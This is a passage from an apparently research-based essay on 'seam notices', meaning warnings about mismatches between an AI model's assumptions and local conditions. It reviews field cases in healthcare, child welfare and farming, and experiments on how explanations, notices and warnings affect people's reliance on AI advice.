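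The case complicates the argument for seam notices. Experienced people with their own source of facts can sometimes correct an output without knowing why it is wrong, so a notice would help them less than a newcomer who sees only the score. Nobody could have written a notice about the zeros until someone discovered them, and after that the sensible response was to fix the queries. The county could have found the zeros sooner by regularly comparing the model's inputs with the source records.

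The tool displayed a score without explaining which inputs produced it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers who saw the inputs might have spotted the false zeros. But they also suggest that workers might have trusted this summary of the records and stopped checking the originals, in which case they would have missed more children at risk. Their data can't show which effect would have been stronger.

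De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that technical problems like this one are common, but that few organisations are willing to be open about them. Published cases therefore come disproportionately from organisations that give researchers access, and may not be typical of failures elsewhere.

### Weak connections and early prototypes

Field studies of AI rarely use the word "seam", but *Seamless Visions, Seamful Realities* (Rubambiza, Sengers and Weatherspoon, 2022) does. It studies digital agriculture, in which sensors, networks and software guide farm work, and uses the idea of seams to examine the fragile infrastructure of rural farms. The researchers wanted designers to anticipate that fragility early, whereas Google's team in Thailand learned about the slow connections once it was in the clinics.

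Infrastructure matters to someone reading a recommendation because missing data can look like a normal result. Suppose a farmer's irrigation program gives no warning about the north field. The soil may be moist enough, or the sensor may have lost its connection three days ago. If the screen looks the same either way, the farmer can't tell which is true, just as a doctor can't tell a healthy patient from one the sepsis model has missed. But the program can measure how long ago the last reading arrived, so it can display "no data since Tuesday" without anyone having to foresee the failure. The farmer might add information the program lacks, such as that the connection always drops when a tractor is parked by the barn.

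Such a notice resembles the old Wi-Fi map, and it is easier to maintain than a notice about a lending rule because it appears and disappears with the fault. Where the connection often fails, though, a program that works offline would be better still. In *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026) recommend offline programs for clinics with few resources, since newer phones can run some models without the internet.

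A tool's advice is also of little use where nobody can follow it. For example, a tool that tells two kinds of stroke apart could help decide which patients an air ambulance should carry, but it would change little in a region without emergency helicopters. Doctors there already know they have no helicopter, so a notice telling them would be pointless. The tool's developer needs that information, preferably before choosing the task.

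Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried several times to fit clinical decision support to its staff. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), it began with decision trees built into its electronic records, which reminded clinicians what to do about some common conditions. The trees were based on the assumption that a manageable set of rules would cover most of what a clinician sees, and they did not handle the variety of patients who came in well.

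Penda next tried an early assistant based on a language model. Penda saw some improvements in care after clinicians received the assistant's feedback, but the tool still didn't fit well enough into their working day. Penda concluded that the assistant had to intervene at the right moments without tiring clinicians with alerts, and that the company had to work closely with clinicians so that they would use it more. It applied these lessons in the next version, AI Consult, and fitted the tool's advice to Kenyan guidelines and its own workflow. The 2025 study used this version.

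At Penda, the people who learned about each mismatch worked for the organisation that could remove it, unlike the Thai nurses or doctors using Epic's model. Penda's stated aim was for the tool to "seamlessly intervene at key decision points", which is the ideal that seamful design criticises. The two approaches were compatible here, because Penda looked for places where its tools failed in practice, much as a seamful workshop would, and then tried to redesign the tools so that clinicians would not have to think about those failures. A notice would still be useful for mismatches that the redesign could not remove, such as when a guideline changes before the next update.

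Google's more recent work on breast screening also looked for mismatches before anyone relied on the output. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 sites in London, where the AI system analysed mammograms without affecting patients' care. The researchers watched for differences in the incoming data and monitored how many women the system would have recalled for more tests. They then adjusted the score at which it recommended a recall to suit the local service. Making this adjustment for each place leaves the people who read the mammograms with one fewer mismatch to consider.

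Evidence from places like Nairobi is scarce. Susanto and colleagues cite a review in which every evaluation of AI in a clinical setting took place in a high-income country, and 91 per cent took place in hospitals or other specialised care. Developers therefore have few studies to show them which of their assumptions fail in a small clinic with a slow internet connection.

### The cases side by side

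The last column of this table gives the most promising response in each case. These responses are inferences, except for the protocol change in Thailand and the redesigns by Epic and Penda, which the organisations carried out.

| Case | What the makers assumed | What was true locally | Who knew | What would probably help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye screening | Clinics could take clear pictures and upload them quickly | Poor light, slow internet, distant specialists | Nurses knew the conditions, Google knew the threshold | Repair: specialists review rejected pictures before referral |
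| Epic's first sepsis model | A clinician's action marks the start of sepsis | Clinicians miss some cases and treat others before the alarm | Epic knew the definition | Repair, with an explanation listing antibiotic orders in the meantime |
| Epic's second sepsis model | A blood count is available early | Many patients have none in the first hour | Epic and the hospital | A notice while the result is missing |
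| Allegheny, missing facts | Screeners can combine the score with the call | They are unsure what the score includes | The tool's developers knew its inputs, screeners heard the call | A notice or a short list of inputs |
| Allegheny, false zeros | The inputs match the records | Some facts reach the model as zero | Nobody at first, though the records were correct | Repair and automatic checks |
| Rural farms | Data arrive reliably | Infrastructure is fragile | Farmers, and software that checks its own connection | An automatic notice, or software that works offline |
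| Penda's early tools | Fixed rules or frequent feedback suit clinicians | Patients vary widely, and alerts tire staff | Clinicians and Penda's quality team | Repair: redesign with the clinicians |

Notices look most promising for the missing blood counts, the silent farm sensors and the screeners' uncertainty about the model's inputs. In all three, the user can use the information immediately, and the organisation can provide it without knowing the details of the individual case. In the Thai clinics, by contrast, users already knew what was wrong but had no way to act on it.

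None of these studies compared the decisions of users who were given a seam notice with those of users who were not. The Allegheny analysis comes closest because it measured real decisions about wrong outputs, but it shows only what experienced workers did without a warning.

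## Whether people decide better when told

Experiments can test questions the field studies leave unanswered, because researchers control who gets which information and know the right answers in advance. Anik and Bunt's participants only rated systems, but other researchers have asked people to make decisions, sometimes while showing them bad advice.

### Heatmaps on a faulty model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, who later ran the experiment on withheld predictions, gave clinicians advice from deliberately faulty models to test whether an explanation would reveal the fault. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states, according to a government health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The participants judged from real cases whether pneumonia,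 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right about 73 per cent of the time.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how researchers deliberately biased one model. They trained it to recognise a patient's age from a chest X-ray, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over appeared very likely to have the disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. For the age model, the heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

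Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62 per cent, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from this drop.

A bias that affects only a minority of patients could therefore cancel the benefit of good predictions for the rest. Suppose one patient in five triggers the bias, the other four get good predictions, and nobody sees a heatmap. The average change in accuracy is 0.8 × 2.9 − 0.2 × 11.3, or roughly zero.

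Attributions can fail to show a mismatch when the deciding fact isn't among the model's inputs. In this experiment the image did contain the evidence, but to use it, a clinician had to notice that the coloured area was in the wrong place, work out that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was treating signs of age as signs of pneumonia. The experiment did not include a written warning that could have spared them those steps, such as "This model reports pneumonia in most patients over 80, whatever their lungs look like." However, a hospital that knew enough to write that warning should stop using the model.

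Other research on medical images also suggests that clinicians may like heatmaps more than they benefit from them. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Attributions such as heatmaps tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions and over-reliance was less clear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar cases or used recognisable concepts improved both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call the evidence fragile. They excluded 90 articles because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

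### Explanations a doctor can check

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reported a better result with written explanations. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the rest got advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

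Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. A doctor can compare a claim such as "the mass has a smooth border" with the scan, which is harder to do with a coloured patch.

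But asking the model to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis, so part of the gain may have come from better advice. The radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. However, there was little sign that the reasoning helped them spot errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they accepted the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who saw the brief version.

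The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. When its first entry and the explanation for it were both wrong, radiologists still adopted that entry 80 per cent of the time.

### Naming what the model lacks

Holstein and colleagues ran the closest test of a seam notice. They recreated the child welfare screeners' problem of not knowing which facts a model has in a task ordinary people could do, predicting house prices with a model's help.

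The 664 participants, recruited online, each priced 24 houses from one US town. For each house, they saw eight facts and the model's predicted price, then entered their own prediction. They learned the actual price after each of the first 12 houses but got no feedback on the other 12, which counted as the test.

The researchers had withheld three of the eight facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. This reduced its accuracy from about 81 to 70 per cent. They then divided the participants at random into three groups:

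- **No notice.** Participants saw all eight facts, but nobody told them which ones the model lacked.
- **One notice.** Before the practice houses, participants read which three facts the model lacked.
- **Repeated notices.** Participants also saw the notice beside every house, with the three facts highlighted, and a suggestion to take them into account.

To find out how people combined the information, Holstein and colleagues fitted an equation to their predictions. In simplified form, it was:

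person's price = a + b × model's price + c × bathrooms + d × heating + e × rating + an adjustment for the house

The weights b to e show how strongly people's predictions followed each item, and they could differ between groups. The researchers then calculated the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the price the equation gave and the price the person entered. A small error means the model's price and the three missing facts explain most of the prices people entered.

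With repeated notices, this error fell to almost half. The change came entirely from people who had spent a lot of time looking at houses online. Without repeated notices, their prices were much harder to explain in this way, probably because they relied more on their own reading of all eight facts. One person who had seen the single notice dismissed the model's predictions partly because they lacked information. Some people who saw repeated notices instead described starting from the model's price and adjusting it for the bathrooms and materials.

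Among people with less experience, repeated notices increased the weight they gave to the rating of materials.

Predictions can fit this equation with little error and still be inaccurate. Someone who always added $10,000 to the model's price when a house had a second bathroom would fit it perfectly, even if buyers in that town paid $25,000 for one. Holstein and colleagues therefore also measured how far each prediction was from the actual price.

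| Group | How much closer people came to the actual price than the model |
|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| One notice | $15,560 |
| Repeated notices | $20,226 |

People beat the model in every group, but neither form of notice improved accuracy significantly over no notice. The $2,760 advantage of repeated notices could be due to chance. Among less experienced people, the single notice made predictions slightly worse, a barely significant difference. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the single notice made these people distrust the model without showing them how to correct it, and that the repeated notices avoided this by limiting their doubts to three particular facts.

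The study can't rule out a benefit for experienced people. Only 172 participants were experienced, an average of fewer than 60 per group. Their errors were smaller with repeated notices, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a moderate improvement to a very slight deterioration.

### What the control group had already learned

People without a notice may have discovered the gap themselves during practice. One reported predicting more than the model when the rating of materials was above six and less when it was lower, which is the kind of adjustment the notices were meant to encourage. Across all groups, 80 per cent of participants mentioned at least one of the missing facts when describing their method. They had only eight facts to look at and saw the right answer after each practice house, so they had a good chance of noticing what the model got wrong.

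A loan officer would find this much harder. If Nadia lets Ahmed's rejection stand, she never learns whether he would have repaid the loan. A child welfare screener may have to consider hundreds of facts and wait months to find out what happened to a family. Holstein and colleagues expect notices to help more in such settings. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

The design also left out an advantage that a seam notice can have, which is showing users which way the model errs. The researchers chose the houses so that the missing facts would raise the model's price for half of them and lower it for the other half, because they didn't want people to succeed with a rule such as "always go higher than the model". A notice about the outdated loan limit can give officers like Nadia almost that kind of rule, because the limit makes Loandao too strict with people who have four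 or five loans and never too lenient.

Telling people about a fact missing from the model can mislead them if the model already partly accounts for it through other facts. The type of heating predicts a house's price quite well on its own. But adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 points for the rating of materials, because other facts about the house already carried most of the same information. A person who adjusts the model's price for heating may therefore count it twice.

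Holstein and colleagues saw no such double counting, but heating was a weak test of it because ten of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating and only 4 per cent of participants mentioned it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls the general mistake "correlation neglect" and includes it in a mathematical model of when AI advice helps people who have information of their own. In lending, a notice might say that Loandao has no data on how long an applicant has held a job. If steady workers also tend to have clean payment histories, the score already reflects some of that steadiness, and an officer who gives full credit for it will be too generous.

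### Adjusting only for what the model lacks

Telling people what an algorithm knows had a clearer benefit in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a series of experiments on predicting demand for products. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers expected people to combine the two predictions with a fixed formula:

final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

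The problem is that w stays the same whether or not the person knows anything extra. Suppose a shop's software predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. The manager knows about a promotion that will add 40 sales of the first product, so she expects 140. She knows nothing extra about the second, but guesses 80. If w is 0.5, her final predictions are 120 and 90. If the software is right apart from the promotion, the best predictions are 140 and 100, so she would have done better to keep her own estimate for the first product and use the software's for the second.

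In the first experiment, people did tend to behave this way, and it increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In the second, showing people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced the error by 25 per cent. In the third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information reduced the error by 34 per cent.

This is the most direct evidence that people can make better predictions when they know what a model leaves out. It also suggests why the house-price notices had less effect. Those notices listed the missing facts with a request to consider them, but didn't explain what to do with the model's price. The third demand experiment encouraged people to keep the algorithm's prediction and change it only to account for information the algorithm lacked.

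Nadia's card could include a similar instruction to judge the application under the five-loan limit and leave the rest of the assessment unchanged. But she would need to know how the limit affected the result, which is easier to work out when the result is a sales figure than when it is only a rejection.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

Unlike a notice about missing facts, which can apply to every case, a warning about an unfamiliar input appears only when the input differs from the training data. Early research on such inputs gave mixed results. Holstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) as one sign that simple warnings of this kind can help people use a model better.

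Liu, Lai and Tan, in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), ran experiments on three prediction tasks with both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and let people explore interactive explanations. People found the AI's help more useful with these explanations, but their decisions improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their existing biases. Results also differed clearly between familiar and unfamiliar cases, so testing only familiar ones may be a poor guide to performance in a new setting.

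More recent experiments offer a reason why people need help when familiar and unfamiliar cases are mixed. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people correct an AI's predictions by too similar an amount in all cases. If predictions are typically 2 units too low for familiar cases and 20 too low for unfamiliar ones, someone who always adds 10 will be 8 too high on the familiar cases and 10 too low on the unfamiliar ones. The same person might do well with only one kind of case, because a single correction would suit every prediction.

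People's predictions in the experiment were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible prediction when they faced a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs than when all their cases were of one kind. The researchers then added a warning for unfamiliar inputs, an "endorsement" for familiar ones, or both. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports that the warning reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35 per cent, the endorsement by 28 per cent, and the two together by 49 per cent. The benefit also held for inputs only slightly outside the range of the training data.

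The endorsements are an interesting addition because seam notices only show users where to doubt a system. Officers who read about the loan limit might begin to distrust Loandao's other decisions, and telling them that the limit doesn't affect people with three loans or fewer could prevent this.

Ahmed's application would not trigger such a warning, because applicants like him are not unusual for Loandao. The result still supports showing a notice only beside rejections that a seam may have affected.

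### Following more or choosing better

Better decisions do not always show that people have learned when to trust an AI. Researchers define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept every output of an accurate system may perform well, but are merely complying with it.

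One way to measure reliance is to ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the two disagree and one of them is right:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed to match the AI | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to match the AI | Correct AI reliance |
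| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

If a person's first answer already agrees with the AI, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI. This is a serious gap for research on seams. An officer such as Marco, who may know only the old loan limit, would reject Ahmed even without Loandao's advice. His decision would not count as over-reliance because he would have made the same mistake on his own, yet he most needs the notice. A test of seam notices should therefore include people who share the model's false assumption and count how often they correct it.

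Researchers can also skip asking for a first answer and compare the final decision with the advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asking 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in 16 online used-car advertisements were reasonable. (This is Joshua Holstein; Kenneth Holstein led the house-price study.) Car experts had determined the right answers in advance.

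GPT-5.1, the language model behind the advice, assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both additions. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right exactly 75 per cent of the time. Dividing their counts by the number of right and wrong verdicts gives these rates:

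| What people saw | Followed a right verdict | Overrode a wrong verdict | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by the share of right decisions, which rose from 61.8 per cent with the simplest display to 66.9 per cent with the fullest. People followed right verdicts more often but overrode wrong ones less often, much as they would have if they had simply agreed with the AI more, so the rise does not show that the extra information helped them judge the advice. A person who accepted every verdict would have scored 75 per cent, better than any of the four groups.

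The gain depended on the AI being right most of the time. If a is the share of verdicts that are right, then:

right decisions = a × rate of following right verdicts + (1 − a) × rate of overriding wrong verdicts

When the AI is right 75 per cent of the time (a = 0.75), the fullest display gives 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4, or 66.9 per cent. If the AI were right only 30 per cent of the time and people behaved in the same way, the simplest display would give 51 per cent and the fullest 48 per cent, so the extra information would do harm. The two displays give the same result when the AI is right about 47 per cent of the time.

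A model with a seam can be accurate overall but less accurate for the group the seam affects. If most of Loandao's rejections of people with four or five loans are wrong, a display that makes officers agree with Loandao more often will lead to worse decisions about those people.

Much of the increase in agreement with the verdict came from cars for which the photographs and the specifications led to the same assessment. When people could see that the two assessments matched, they followed correct verdicts 80.0 per cent of the time instead of 70.8, and overrode wrong ones 25.0 per cent of the time instead of 37.5. Yet the verdict was no more likely to be correct for these cars than for the others. Both assessments came from the same language model, which may have made the same mistake twice. When the assessments differed, seeing the difference had almost no effect on what people did. The display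 included no guidance on what a conflict meant or how to respond to one.

Explanations worked slightly better than the separate assessments. They led people to accept more of the right verdicts without significantly reducing how often people overrode wrong ones. But they didn't help people tell the two apart.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

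A seam notice could produce the opposite effect by making people disagree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. Imagine ten rejections of applicants with four or five loans, six of them wrong. Without a notice, officers overturn two of the six wrong rejections and one of the four right ones, so they make five correct decisions. With a notice, they overturn five of the wrong rejections and three of the right ones, so they make six correct decisions. Accuracy improves, but the notice raises the rate of overturning by 50 percentage points for wrong and right rejections alike, so officers are no better at telling which applicants the bank should accept.

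For the loan limit, this may not matter much if the notice leads to a manual review. The officer only has to recognise that the old rule may have affected the decision, and the underwriter can then look for other reasons to refuse. In Allegheny County, experienced workers could often correct wrong scores because they could check them against the family's records. Many people in these experiments had to accept or reject the advice with no further information.

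### How the notices differed

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. The methods differ in three ways that matter for a seam notice: whether the information was specific to the case, whether it indicated the direction of a likely error, and whether people could do something useful with it.

| Experiment | Specific to the case? | Direction of error? | Useful action? | Result |
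|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps from biased models | Yes | No | Discount the prediction, if the reader understood the map | No recovery from the bias |
| House prices, one notice | No | No | Adjust for three facts | Less experienced people did slightly worse |
| House prices, repeated notices | Partly: same text, but the facts differed for each house | No | Adjust for three facts | People combined facts differently, with no significant gain |
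| Product demand, features shown | No | No | Adjust for private information | 25% less error |
| Unfamiliar-input warnings | Yes | No | Make a larger correction | 35% closer to the best prediction |
| Car prices, separate assessments | Yes | No | None suggested | More agreement, whether the AI was right or wrong |

The more successful interventions made it clearer when to depart from the AI. The warnings marked the cases that needed a larger correction, and the list of features helped people recognise when they had information the algorithm lacked. Information about a particular case isn't enough by itself. The heatmaps and the car assessments both changed from case to case, but people had to work out what they implied.

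Nadia's notice states the direction of a likely error, which none of these notices did. It also applies to an identifiable group of applications and suggests a manual review. It might therefore work better than anything in the table. That prediction is based on experiments with houses, products and cars, though, and loan officers may respond differently.

### Comparisons still to run

The most obvious missing experiment would compare the decisions of loan officers who are given a notice about a real seam with those of officers who are not. The model should be right on some applications and wrong on others, both among the applicants the seam affects and among the rest, to show whether the notice helps officers catch errors or only makes them distrust the model. The officers should not learn the right answers during the experiment, because the house-price study suggests that feedback can teach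 a control group the information in the notice.

A further comparison could test what each part of the notice adds. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes telling people how an AI performs on particular kinds of cases. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classes this as a category-based approach, since it describes the AI's accuracy in a given context and doesn't mark individual outputs. For Loandao, such a description might be "often wrong when it rejects people with four or five loans". One group of officers could get only this description, a second could also get the reason (the limit changed in 2021), and a third could get the description, the reason and the suggested review. If the description alone worked as well as the full notice, the bank could write it from its error records without tracing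 the cause.

None of the experiments compared a seam notice with the other responses to a mismatch in the same task. A counterfactual might work as well as a notice for officers who know the current limit. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways of supporting people's decisions, but it had only 18 people for each and did not include a notice of a mismatch.

The comparison should also include automatic referral. In research on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that the best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent uncertain ones to people. With cases divided this way, showing people the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing. That favours sorting cases over informing users, but sorting by confidence would probably not send Ahmed's case to a person, because the old records strongly supported rejecting him. An experiment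 could instead test the rule that refers rejections by the number of loans, and count the wrong rejections it caught that officers with a notice missed.

The car experiment was also short, taking a median of 17 minutes, while an officer might see the same notice every working day for months and stop reading it. Researchers could also leave the notice on the screen after the bank has retrained the model, and count how many correct rejections officers send for review because of the outdated warning.
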